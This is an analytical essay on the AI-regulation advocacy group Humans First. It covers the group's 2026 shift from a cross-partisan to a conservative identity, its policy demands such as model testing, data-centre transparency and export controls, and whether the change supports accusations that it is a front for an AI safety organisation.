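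When he left, the group lost the conservative who had thought most about AI. Kremer's strength is organising, and many of the people who joined her came from campaigns. Barron, the communications adviser, had spoken for Trump's 2016 campaign in the media, according to Transformer. Sarah Makin had been a senior adviser to the president and vice president in Trump's first administration. Ken Mayo, a contractor who works on coalitions, had run field operations for Trump in the Florida primary, and Tom Gaitens had been a Trump delegate.

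The group credited Gaitens with having earlier helped to recruit Kremer. Some of the conservative network that became visible after April therefore already had ties to the group while it still called itself nonpartisan.

The new advisers had earned their credentials mostly in earlier campaigns and the first Trump administration. They knew how his movement works, but that did not give the group access to the people advising him on AI in August.

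### Two groups that chose differently

Other campaigners for AI regulation faced the same problem in 2026 and solved it differently. Humans in Control stayed cross-partisan, with one organisation and no separate wings. Like Humans First, it uses the term "cross-partisan" loosely, and its job advertisement *Distributed Organizing Manager* called the group "nonpartisan" instead. Paid staff train volunteers, who recruit and lead their own teams, and the group concentrates on states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries.

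That timeline makes the design easier to sustain. Humans in Control wants the winner of the 2028 election to act on AI in early 2029, so its volunteers can question candidates from both parties while the candidates are still forming their views. It supports efforts to win safeguards from the current administration but does not depend on them. Humans First, which was asking Trump to act in May 2026, had much more to lose from looking friendly to Democrats.

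Humans in Control has never had to explain a change of identity, but it could still fail to win conservatives over. It acknowledged that it "may not succeed in earning trust across political lines" and that it needed a more politically diverse team. Its executive director, Jon Warnow, co-founded the climate group 350.org, so critics could make the same criticisms of him that they made of the former climate organisers at Humans First. Under its published rules, the group accepts gifts from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. Its announcement did not name its existing donors.

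Public First Action kept a structure much closer to the one Humans First abandoned. It is a bipartisan 501(c)(4) with three political action committees: Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third is bipartisan. In July, Public First Action announced, under its own name, a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed guardrails on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, the project opened with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the intended audience as conservatives who say they want rules for AI.

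Public First Action's example bears on Kremer's claim that left and right could not work in one organization. The group can operate on both sides because it reaches voters mainly through advertising. A Republican who sees an advertisement praising Hawley does not have to attend meetings with Democrats or accept a Democrat as a leader. Kremer was trying to build a movement with members, where her argument about trust is much stronger.

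The Public First approach also gives critics less to expose, because the bipartisan group behind the conservative project announced its role. The project gains access by being useful to sitting members of Congress, which requires money that Humans First does not appear to have. But conservatives may discount the message once they know who is behind it, particularly since Anthropic gave the group $20 million and some of Trump's allies are openly hostile to that company.

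Public First Action's funding is only partly public. The group had raised $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic had given nothing after its first gift, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported. If the total includes that gift, about $60 million came from other backers. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology interests, notes that those backers are not public. The donor and amount of the group's largest known gift are public, whereas Humans First has named its first lender but not disclosed the amount of the loan.

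## Did the policies change, or only the presentation?

Schachtel wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product", implying that Humans First wanted the same things before and after April. That is about half right. The group has called for government restraints on powerful AI from the start, and its people had already voiced several demands that look like results of the rebrand. But its priorities changed considerably. Data centres replaced political money as its main campaign, and by October it was asking for visa restrictions, which nobody in the group seems to have mentioned in March.

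### The programme before the rebrand

The group's first campaign, the pledge to refuse "Big AI" money, needed no legislation. The 11 companies on its list included Palantir, OpenAI and X. Jeremy Ornstein told NBC News that the movement wanted politicians of every kind to "stand up to big AI money in politics".

Humans First also supported Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed Florida AI Bill of Rights. Under the bill, children would have needed a parent's permission to have accounts with companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. According to Spitfire News, the state Senate passed it, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, said in March that his chamber would not vote on it. Kremer took a delegation to Perez's office for that reason.

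At the Manhattan town hall, one organiser also praised a national AI policy framework from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. The group was therefore already recommending Republican proposals to a mostly liberal audience a month before it called itself conservative.

Kremer's Washington Times article of 8 April covered many more issues. She wrote that people at a conservative conference had told her about data centres, electricity bills and lost jobs. She also wrote about children who had killed themselves after chatbots manipulated them, and warned that cyberattacks, terrorism and loss of control over AI "threaten human extinction". She accused technology billionaires of hypocrisy for opposing regulation in the name of beating China while seeking to sell China advanced chips. She asked for "commonsense regulations and safeguards" but proposed no specific rule. The article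 shows what the conservative wing was saying just before the rebrand, and the left wing might not have agreed with all of it.

| Subject | Up to 8 April | After the rebrand |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' political money | Main campaign: politicians should refuse it | Kremer still attacks it, but it is no longer the main campaign |
| Children | Support for the Florida bill | Named among the dangers in the May letter and on the data-centre site |
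| Powerful models | Warnings about loss of control, with no specific rule | Mandatory testing and government approval |
| Data centres | Kremer passes on voters' worries | National campaign for transparency and local protection |
| Sales abroad | Kremer attacks chip sales to China | Export controls |
| Visas | No known position | Restrictions |

The pledge was probably a worse fit for the new organisation. Elon Musk, who controls X, was one of the largest Republican donors of 2024, so the pledge would have been a greater sacrifice for many Republicans than it was for Democrats. The group does not appear to have explained why the campaign faded.

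### The May letter

Humans First sent its letter to Trump on Friday 15 May, and the press had it by Monday. The letter asked for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models (the most capable ones) before companies deploy them.

The letter's reasons included threats to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, the financial system, election integrity, biosecurity and the military. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, it also said people already use AI for cyberattacks, targeted disinformation and automated fraud, and complained that some companies had discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes the letter's argument that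 no private corporation should have "unilateral authority" to deploy such technology. The signatories compared AI with nuclear materials, which governments control strictly, and with aircraft, which regulators must certify. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," they wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

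Approval was the most ambitious part. Testing alone leaves a company free to release a model whatever the result, so the government could stop a release only if the law also required its approval. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models for security reviews, so some testing was under way voluntarily. Axios reported that even the officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval of models. So Humans First was asking for more than the strongest supporters of oversight inside the administration wanted.

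The demand was new for the group, but not for the wider debate. A few days earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had written to the White House about which risks reviewers should examine before approving a model. Its list included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that evade human oversight or copy themselves.

Trump's order followed on 2 June. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft called it the first order to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI. Kremer's side got a version of the testing it had asked for, but the review was voluntary and the government could not refuse approval.

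Around three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, doubted that the letter would change policy by itself. He thought the coalition mattered more, because it could work in the states, fund candidates and speak to church groups.

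### Data centres

Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, an 18 June preview of its data-centre site, accuses AI companies of using secret deals, non-disclosure agreements and shell companies to build without residents' informed consent. But it also says, "We do not support a national data center moratorium." Kremer took the same position in July.

The site defends every community's right "to fight for transparency, a fair deal, and protection of local resources", which is weaker than a right to refuse a project. A council could disclose every document, negotiate a good price for the land and still approve the project over residents' objections without breaking any rule the site proposes.

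The page also connects the buildings to the technology inside them, saying that companies are training dangerous systems "in facilities your community didn't agree to host". It lists seven risks, beginning with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk, the concern for which CAIS is best known.

A sceptic could read the data-centre campaign as an indirect way of slowing AI, since companies need data centres to train larger models. The group's rejection of a moratorium counts against this reading, because a national halt would slow AI far more than a series of local disputes. But the rejection is not conclusive, since a group that wanted a slowdown might still avoid a demand that Trump would reject at once.

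Conservatives were fighting data centres before Humans First existed. In December 2025, *A grassroots NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds* (Roytburg, 2025) described local opposition to the AI building boom. By the following July, Representative Byron Donalds was promising in ads for his campaign for governor to "protect Florida families and communities from data centers" (E&E News, *The right rises against data centers*). The simplest explanation for the group's new campaign is that Kremer took up an issue her audience already cared about.

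### The October platform

The "America First AI Policy" platform, which Gold reported on 16 October, proposed export controls and visa restrictions. The export controls had clear precedents in the group's material. Kremer had complained in April about selling chips to China, and the May letter had complained about selling AI systems abroad.

The visa proposal is the position most likely to have come with the group's new politics. Humans First took the populists' side on an issue that had already split Trump's coalition, and it was also following the administration. A week earlier, *Trump administration blocks tech companies from visa program* (Talcott and Mueller, 2026) reported a crackdown that included a large investigation of visa fraud at universities, announced at an event with Vice President JD Vance.

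The label "America First" doesn't by itself commit a group to any of this. *America First AI Agenda* (2025), from the America First Policy Institute, a separate conservative organisation, defined the position as making sure that America "leads the world in developing and adopting AI for human flourishing". Both Kremer and opponents of new rules could agree with that definition.

### How much of this is CAIS's programme?

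CAIS is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to assess them for catastrophic risks. The governor vetoed it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for stricter control of advanced chips to keep them from hostile states and terrorists.

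Two of the demands Humans First made after April, safety testing of powerful models and tighter export controls, therefore overlap with CAIS's. The May letter even used the nuclear comparison. A front for CAIS would also be expected to make these demands.

Other parts of the two programmes differ or conflict. Local disputes about noise, water and electricity have little to do with the catastrophic risks that CAIS was set up to reduce. The visa policies seem to conflict, since *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed making it easier for foreign AI scientists to come to the United States. A policy could restrict ordinary technology workers while admitting a few leading researchers, but "visa restrictions" would still be an odd request for Hendrycks to plant.

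The clearest difference appeared in the autumn, when CAIS backed a petition led by popular online video creators. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Humans First was meanwhile describing itself as "pro-innovation" and its policy as "America First". Both groups worry about surveillance and AI's effects on children, but they present quite different remedies.

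How far this counts against Schachtel depends on what he meant by the product. If he meant a general belief that AI is dangerous and that government should restrain it, Humans First changed only the presentation. The left coalition's own recruiting supports him on this, since it described two organisations with similar policy goals. If he meant CAIS's programme, the group now supports only part of it and makes demands that CAIS does not share. A sponsor could allow these differences because they make the group more convincing to conservatives, so they are only moderate evidence of independence.

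### Direction, persuasion or separate reasoning

Where the two programmes agree, CAIS could have told Humans First what to ask for, CAIS staff could have convinced the group's leaders, or conservatives could have reached the same conclusion by themselves. The explanation may differ between demands.

The best evidence that people reached their views independently of CAIS is what they said before they had any contact with it. By his own account, Joe Allen objected to transhumanism before the talks about founding the group. Bannon had been warning his audience about AI and jobs for more than a year before he signed the letter. Export controls have independent support too. In September the America First Policy Institute published an opinion piece about advanced chips reaching China again. It called for American and European trade policy to keep China behind.

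Some of the letter's signatories are hard to sort into one of the two camps. Jason Van Beek signed as an official of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years. But he had also spent 20 years advising John Thune, now the Republican leader in the Senate, according to his biography in the institute's response to Trump's AI plan (Van Beek 2025). Geoffrey Miller, the conservative Effective Altruist, signed as well. When people like these make a demand, the question of whether it is conservative or comes from the AI safety movement may have no useful answer.

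Kremer looks more like someone who was persuaded, at least about the gravest risks. She has attributed her interest in AI to social media and to stories of chatbots manipulating children, ordinary reasons for a conservative activist to want regulation. She doesn't seem to have warned about human extinction before she joined Humans First, and her article warned about it in terms that anyone at CAIS might have used. In The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, she said that a ham sandwich in New York faces more regulation than AI, a comparison that AI safety campaigners often make. People who take up a cause commonly learn its vocabulary from earlier campaigners, so Kremer could have learned the argument from CAIS and still believe it.

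A draft of the May letter with changes that CAIS staff required would be direct evidence that CAIS directed Humans First, as would a policy condition in the loan agreement. Without such documents, the most informative event would be a public disagreement between the two groups over something that matters to CAIS. If Congress debated an international slowdown and Humans First campaigned against it, it would be hard to believe that CAIS was directing the group. If Humans First reversed a position soon after CAIS did, and gave no reason of its own, Schachtel's account would be much more plausible.

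### The censorship charge

Schachtel's most serious policy claim was that the movement behind Humans First wants to control what AI systems may "say, think, and produce". The three kinds of regulation relevant to this claim threaten speech to different degrees.

Some rules govern what a model may say, such as whether a chatbot must give or avoid a certain view of an election. Rules on dangerous capabilities concern what someone could do with the model's help, such as make a pathogen or break into a power grid. The two overlap, because instructions for making a pathogen are also words, but an examiner can test whether a model can provide them without assessing the political views it expresses. Child-protection rules, including age verification, mostly determine who may use a service and on what terms.

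None of Humans First's public demands is a rule of the first kind. Testing and approval concern dangerous capabilities. Export controls serve a similar purpose by limiting who can obtain powerful chips or models. The Florida bill is a child-protection measure. The money pledge, the data-centre campaign and the visa restrictions don't regulate what models produce at all.

Schachtel also predicted in The Dossier that institutions with "no meaningful conservative or even libertarian representation" would set and enforce the standards. Two months later Humans First asked Trump to impose them by executive order, which would have put his own appointees in charge. The prediction could still come true under a later president, since the power to approve models would pass to whoever won the next election.

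The worry deserves a serious answer because an official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars doesn't need to issue a censorship order. The official can raise concerns about a model's answers, let the application wait, and leave the company to guess what would speed it up. The company would probably give in without going to court, and the public might never find out.

The letter gives this worry some support. It listed election integrity among the things AI threatens, and targeted disinformation among the harms already occurring. ARI's list of possible subjects for review included "manipulation and influence operations". A test could measure a capability, such as whether a model can run thousands of fake accounts, but testing whether it repeats false claims about an election would require someone to decide which claims are false. Kremer, who denied the result of the 2020 election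 and complains that technology companies silenced people with doubts about COVID, has more reason than most to see that danger.

Recent American governments have also been willing to pressure AI companies. In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, called the administration's approach dangerous and unconstitutional in *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”*, published by his office. He argued that its "vague definition of ideological neutrality" would push companies with federal contracts to avoid answers that might upset the president. Markey is a partisan opponent, but an order about ideology in chatbots is much closer to a rule on what models may say than anything Humans First has proposed.

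Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is another example. The company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", over concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration declared it a supply chain risk. The dispute shows that officials will use security powers against a company that defies them, though it wasn't about a chatbot's opinions. In October Emil Michael, the Defense Department under secretary, suggested that export controls could serve a similar purpose. Stan (2026) reported the remark in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, three days after the Humans First platform came out. Officials could thus discipline American companies with controls meant to keep chips or models from foreign rivals.

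These cases are also part of the reply to Schachtel. The government did this without any general power to approve models, so refusing to create that power would not protect companies from political pressure. A well-drafted law might protect them better by listing the dangerous capabilities that examiners may test for, forbidding examiners to consider political viewpoint, setting a deadline for decisions and letting companies appeal to a court.

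Such limits only work if outsiders can see the rules. In June the administration pressed for restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported growing criticism of the policy. By 9 September the White House had not published the framework for its voluntary reviews, and in a letter that day ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it and develop it openly. So it is possible to want AI systems reviewed and also object to reviewing them in secret. Humans First would be easier to defend if its published demands included limits on the approval power, but the passages of its own letter that appeared in the press contain none.

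Age checks raise a more immediate problem. A company can't ask for a parent's permission unless it knows which users are children, and it may have to check everyone to find out. Adults might have to upload an identity document before talking to a chatbot, which would link their names to conversations they had expected to keep private. Spitfire News pointed out that hackers had already stolen such records, affecting tens of thousands of people. When the organisers in Manhattan asked who was worried about mass surveillance, nearly everyone raised a hand, but the group was supporting a bill that would probably have required more of it. Allen told the reporter he thought the objection was "bullshit".

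A better answer than his is that the Florida provision would have covered only accounts with companion chatbots, not most of the internet. Its supporters could reasonably think that the danger to children justified some inconvenience for adults. The method of checking would have determined how much privacy adults lost. A parent's confirmation through an existing family account reveals less than a scan of every user's driving licence.

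This part of the programme is also the hardest to blame on Effective Altruists. DeSantis proposed the bill himself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI must serve human flourishing* recommended age verification for the AI applications that children use most. In August the America First Policy Institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (2026) called for AI policy to shield children, give parents rather than platforms authority over their upbringing, and prevent censorship. It evidently treated protecting children and protecting speech as compatible.

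Schachtel feared that progressives would use safety rules to suppress conservative speech, while critics on the left, such as Spitfire News, feared that conservatives would use them to suppress speech about sexuality and gender. Spitfire News argued that Senator Blackburn, whom a Humans First organiser had praised, had strongly hinted that another of her child-safety bills was meant to keep information about transgender people from children. In July it described the Humans First site as full of conservative language about heritage, child safety and parents' rights, and said that "child safety" often disguises hostility to gay and transgender people. Both objections concern the discretion that a vague safety law gives to whoever enforces it, and a narrower law would largely meet both.

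## Does the rebrand confirm the accusation?

Schachtel took the April announcement as vindication, and The Dossier ran a follow-up whose title begins "The Dossier is vindicated". His remark that you can "change the wrapper on a product" evidently comes from that follow-up, since it is not in the March essay. The Washington Examiner quoted only that sentence, so any reconstruction of his argument has to rely on it. The rebrand supports the accusation only slightly, because a group that nobody secretly directed could easily have made the same change.

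### The wrapper argument

The argument is that Humans First was not an authentic movement because it changed its identity in April, and an authentic movement does not change its identity on demand. That conclusion does not by itself establish the original charge, because a group can be inauthentic without being a front for Effective Altruists. For example, a start-up run by professional organisers who answer only to themselves would also fail Schachtel's test.

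Some of his readers doubted the first premise. In the comments under The Dossier's follow-up, one called communism "an actual movement capable of doing a 180 overnight" and gave the date June 1941. Another comment added 1939. The American Communist Party campaigned against fascism until Stalin made his pact with Hitler in August 1939. It then opposed American involvement in the war, but supported it after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

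The example is weaker evidence against Schachtel than it first seems. Many of the party's members were sincere, but the party took its line from Moscow, and the reader who raised the example conceded that the movement was "highly centralized". Schachtel believed roughly the same about Humans First, that its conservatives were real but somebody elsewhere decided what the organisation stood for.

The National Rifle Association is a better counterexample. In 1977 its leaders planned to focus on sport and conservation and move the headquarters out of Washington. At that year's annual meeting, members who wanted to fight gun control voted them out in a single night. The association became far more political and kept its name. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a leading civil rights group, organised black and white activists together until December 1966, when it narrowly voted to exclude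 its white members. Its leaders wanted white activists to work in white communities instead, much as Kremer later argued that left and right should each organise their own people.

Authentic movements therefore do change, sometimes overnight. But in both of these cases people inside the organisation voted for the change, and nobody has reported a vote at Humans First.

Kremer's earlier movement changed more gradually. According to Transformer, she said at the rally on 6 January 2021 that the Tea Party had "morphed into something bigger and better", meaning MAGA. The Tea Party began as a protest against government spending, but many of its supporters also supported Trump, who ran in 2016 on a promise not to cut Social Security or Medicare.

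Schachtel's second premise is also doubtful, because it is unclear whether the ideology of Humans First changed. Waugh (2022) complains that research on social movements often confuses an ideology with a "frame", the way a movement presents an issue to win people over. An organisation can also replace its leaders or address a different audience without anyone in it changing their mind, which is mostly what happened here. Kremer was already a conservative before April, McCoy was a progressive, and neither changed their views. The group's priorities changed, but it kept asking for government restraints on powerful AI.

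This creates a problem for the wrapper image. Either the group's beliefs changed in April along with the wrapper, or only the wrapper changed, which also happens at authentic organisations.

The Check My Ads Institute is an activist group that tries to stop advertising money from reaching outlets it accuses of disinformation or hate speech. On its front page, under the heading "Our playbook works", the institute once boasted of cutting Breitbart's advertising income by 90%. It removed references to that work from the page shortly after Republicans won the 2024 election, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-conservative disinformation group quietly rebranded following Trump victory*. The removal is no reason to think someone else was running the institute, though a critic could fairly call it evasive.

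Opponents of Humans First also manage their public image. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reported that Build American AI, the industry-backed group that Nathan Leamer runs, built a mailing list mostly through paid advertisements and then presented it as evidence of "grassroots" activism. The same article noted that Public First Action, on the other side, presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, is a technology company worth $380 billion.

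### What confirmation requires

In everyday speech, to confirm or vindicate a suspicion is to show that it is true. Philosophers of science often use "confirm" in a weaker sense, in which an event confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. This requires the event to have been more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. A wet street in the morning is good evidence for rain over a dry night, because streets are rarely wet after dry nights. It is little help in deciding whether the cause was rain or a street-cleaning lorry, since either would have left the street wet.

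So it isn't enough for Schachtel that the rebrand fits his account. It also has to fit the other accounts less well. There are three main possibilities:

- **A directed front:** the CAIS staff who founded Humans First were still directing it in April.
- **An independent group:** CAIS started Humans First, but by April the group's own leaders were making the decisions and thought a conservative organisation would achieve more.
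- **A broken coalition:** left and right sincerely tried to share an organisation and could not make it work.

The last two overlap, since an independent group can also be a sincere coalition. They differ in whether the leaders preferred a conservative group or fell back on one.

Writing the event into the hypothesis makes this kind of comparison unfair, and it is easy to do. "A sincere coalition that broke down in April" predicts the April change perfectly only because it already includes that change. A fair comparison depends on how often a sincere coalition of this kind would break down so soon. The same applies to "a front that rebrands whenever someone exposes it".

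### How likely the change was

Hidden directors who wanted Republican votes would have had good reason to want a conservative group, and no members to consult before creating one. Sacks's attack would have made the bipartisan version much less useful to them. But they could also have closed the group and started again under a new name, or kept quiet until the criticism died down. The rebrand drew new attention to the group's origins and led Allen to leave. It also put Kremer in charge, and a well-known activist with her own following is harder to control than a hired manager.

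An independent group could just as easily have made the change. New leaders often bring in their own people and drop arrangements they dislike, and Kremer was writing about MAGA as "our movement" before the announcement. But the timing makes this explanation harder to accept, because CAIS was still looking for someone to lead the conservative wing around the turn of the year. The group would have had to become independent within about three months, while owing CAIS money.

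The rebrand could also have followed the breakup of a coalition. New political alliances often fail, and in this one, people who had worked for Trump and for Harris were trying to build a movement together while the president's AI adviser attacked it. But nobody involved has described a quarrel or failed campaign that ended the alliance.

Working with both parties did not stop Public First Action from raising money that year. It took in $20 million in the ten days before it announced its total on 30 June, Axios reported, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs. The comparison is loose, however, because Public First Action did not have to keep activists from both sides in one movement.

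All three accounts make the April change fairly likely, which is why the change does so little to separate them.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far an event should move someone's belief in a hypothesis. It multiplies the person's prior odds by the probability of the event under the hypothesis, divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

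Suppose someone thinks Humans First was either a directed front or an independent group, and considered the two equally likely before April. If a front had a 0.5 chance of making the change and an independent group 0.4, a front was 1.25 times as likely to make it, and belief in the front rises from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.2, a front was three times as likely to make the change, and belief rises to 75%.

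| Assumption | Chance of the rebrand if a front | Chance if independent | Belief in a front after the rebrand | Belief had the group stayed bipartisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A front was slightly more likely to change | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% | 45% |
| A front was three times as likely to change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 33% |
| Sacks's attack would have moved almost any group | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | 40% |
| A front would rather have kept its bipartisan cover | 0.3 | 0.4 | 43% | 54% |

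People on both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the likelihoods. To move from even odds to 75%, a reader must believe that a front was three times as likely as an independent group to turn conservative that spring. Even if a front was certain to do so, the independent group's chance could be at most one in three. That seems too low for a group that had just recruited Kremer and wanted something from a Republican government. Even at 75%, the charge would have a one-in-four chance of being false.

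The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who thought before April that there was only a 20% chance the group was a front would end at 24% with the first pair of likelihoods and 43% with the second.

The rebrand is even less informative when a broken coalition is included as a third explanation. Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of one third, and the probability of the April change is 0.5 if the group was a front, 0.4 if it was independent and 0.6 if it was a coalition under strain. After the rebrand, the probability that the group was a front is still one third.

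### The accusation as a cause of the change

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that collapses because a false rumour of insolvency leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money. The collapse is weak evidence that the bank was insolvent beforehand, because the rumour could have ruined a sound bank too. Whoever started the rumour might still feel vindicated.

Something similar may have happened to Humans First. Transformer thought criticism helped bring about the rebrand, and the critics had warned that progressives were using the group to reach conservatives. Honest or not, a group that needed Trump's attention had a strong reason to respond by removing the progressives. If the pressure was strong enough to move nearly any group in that position, both likelihoods rise and their ratio shrinks towards one. In the example with 0.8 and 0.7, the rebrand moves belief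 only from 50% to 53%.

The essay and the rebrand should therefore not be counted as two separate pieces of evidence. How much this weakens Schachtel's argument depends on whether the criticism caused the change, and nobody in the group has said publicly that it did. If the founders had already decided to split before the essay appeared, the two would be separate evidence, but the split would look less like a cover-up, since there would have been no exposure to respond to.

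### Two kinds of cover

Schachtel's March essay in The Dossier opened by describing how to sell regulation while Trump is in power: build a "bipartisan movement", recruit a "War Room" correspondent and rely on appearances. Anyone who accepted this account would have expected the group to protect its bipartisan image. In April it gave up that image, and the recruited correspondent left. The rebrand is, if anything, mild evidence against this narrower version of the charge, as in the last row of the table.

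Schachtel's broader claim holds up better. He wrote that the group's genius lay "not in its ideas, but in its packaging", and that its makers had disguised it as something "liberty loving Americans could believe in". A conservative organisation fits that description at least as well as a bipartisan one. But the claim is so broad that it would fit almost anything the group did to appeal to conservatives. Schachtel did not predict in March that the group would drop its left wing, and an explanation he could fit to the event afterwards earns him less credit than a forecast would have.

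The March essay suggests he would not have read continued bipartisanship as innocent, since it treated the mixture of left and right as part of the deception. Other critics objected to both the bipartisan and conservative forms of the group, or to groups like it. In late April the Bull Moose Project said the Effective Altruists' method was to "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship", the Washington Examiner reported. In June The Daily Wire wrote that the now conservative group's "populist packaging" was familiar but its contents were "something else entirely". A month later Curtis put "conservative" in quotation marks in a headline about a hidden left-wing network.

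These are different writers, and each may have been consistent. But no single person can count both the rebrand and staying bipartisan as evidence of a front. If the rebrand makes a front more likely, staying bipartisan would have made it less likely, as the last column of the table shows. Someone whose belief rises from 50% to 75% because of the rebrand has to accept that it would have fallen to 33% if the group had stayed bipartisan.

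The idea that the rebrand was cover also assumes that a conservative image must hide another allegiance. Geoffrey Miller, the conservative Effective Altruist who defended the group in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, does not fit that assumption well, since he would not have had to hide or change any of his beliefs to remain a member after April.

### The best case for The Dossier

Schachtel's argument is stronger if it rests on how the group changed. Humans First abandoned its founding structure less than two months after its first public posts. An organisation with active members, local chapters and regular donors would normally have had to argue over such a change, and some members or donors would have complained in public. The one prominent dissenter was Allen, whom The Dossier considered a co-founder, and his objections did not stop the change. A few people could evidently redirect the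 organisation within weeks, and nobody has said who they were.

The conservatives also simply kept the group's name, whereas equal partners who separate might both choose new names or fight over the old one. This resembles a company keeping a brand name people recognise while changing what it sells and to whom. A new conservative organisation with a new name would have looked more like an honest parting. It would also have been fairer to the progressives who joined a nonpartisan movement in March and then found its name on a conservative one.

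Keeping the name is the weaker of these two points. Allen was using the phrase "Humans First" on the right before the group existed, so it was a natural name for a conservative organisation. Sacks had also just attacked the name in front of millions of people, so a front trying to escape its reputation would have had good reason to drop it.

The speed is more telling, though the group's youth explains much of it. NBC News was still calling it "a nascent group hosting small gatherings" in March, so there were few members to consult. But Schachtel was still partly right. An organisation that a handful of people can turn around in a month does not take its direction from ordinary participants, and Humans First had introduced itself as a "social movement" that would put AI's future in their hands. The speed does not show who made the decision, because CAIS staff, an independent board, or Kremer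 and a few colleagues could all have acted just as fast.
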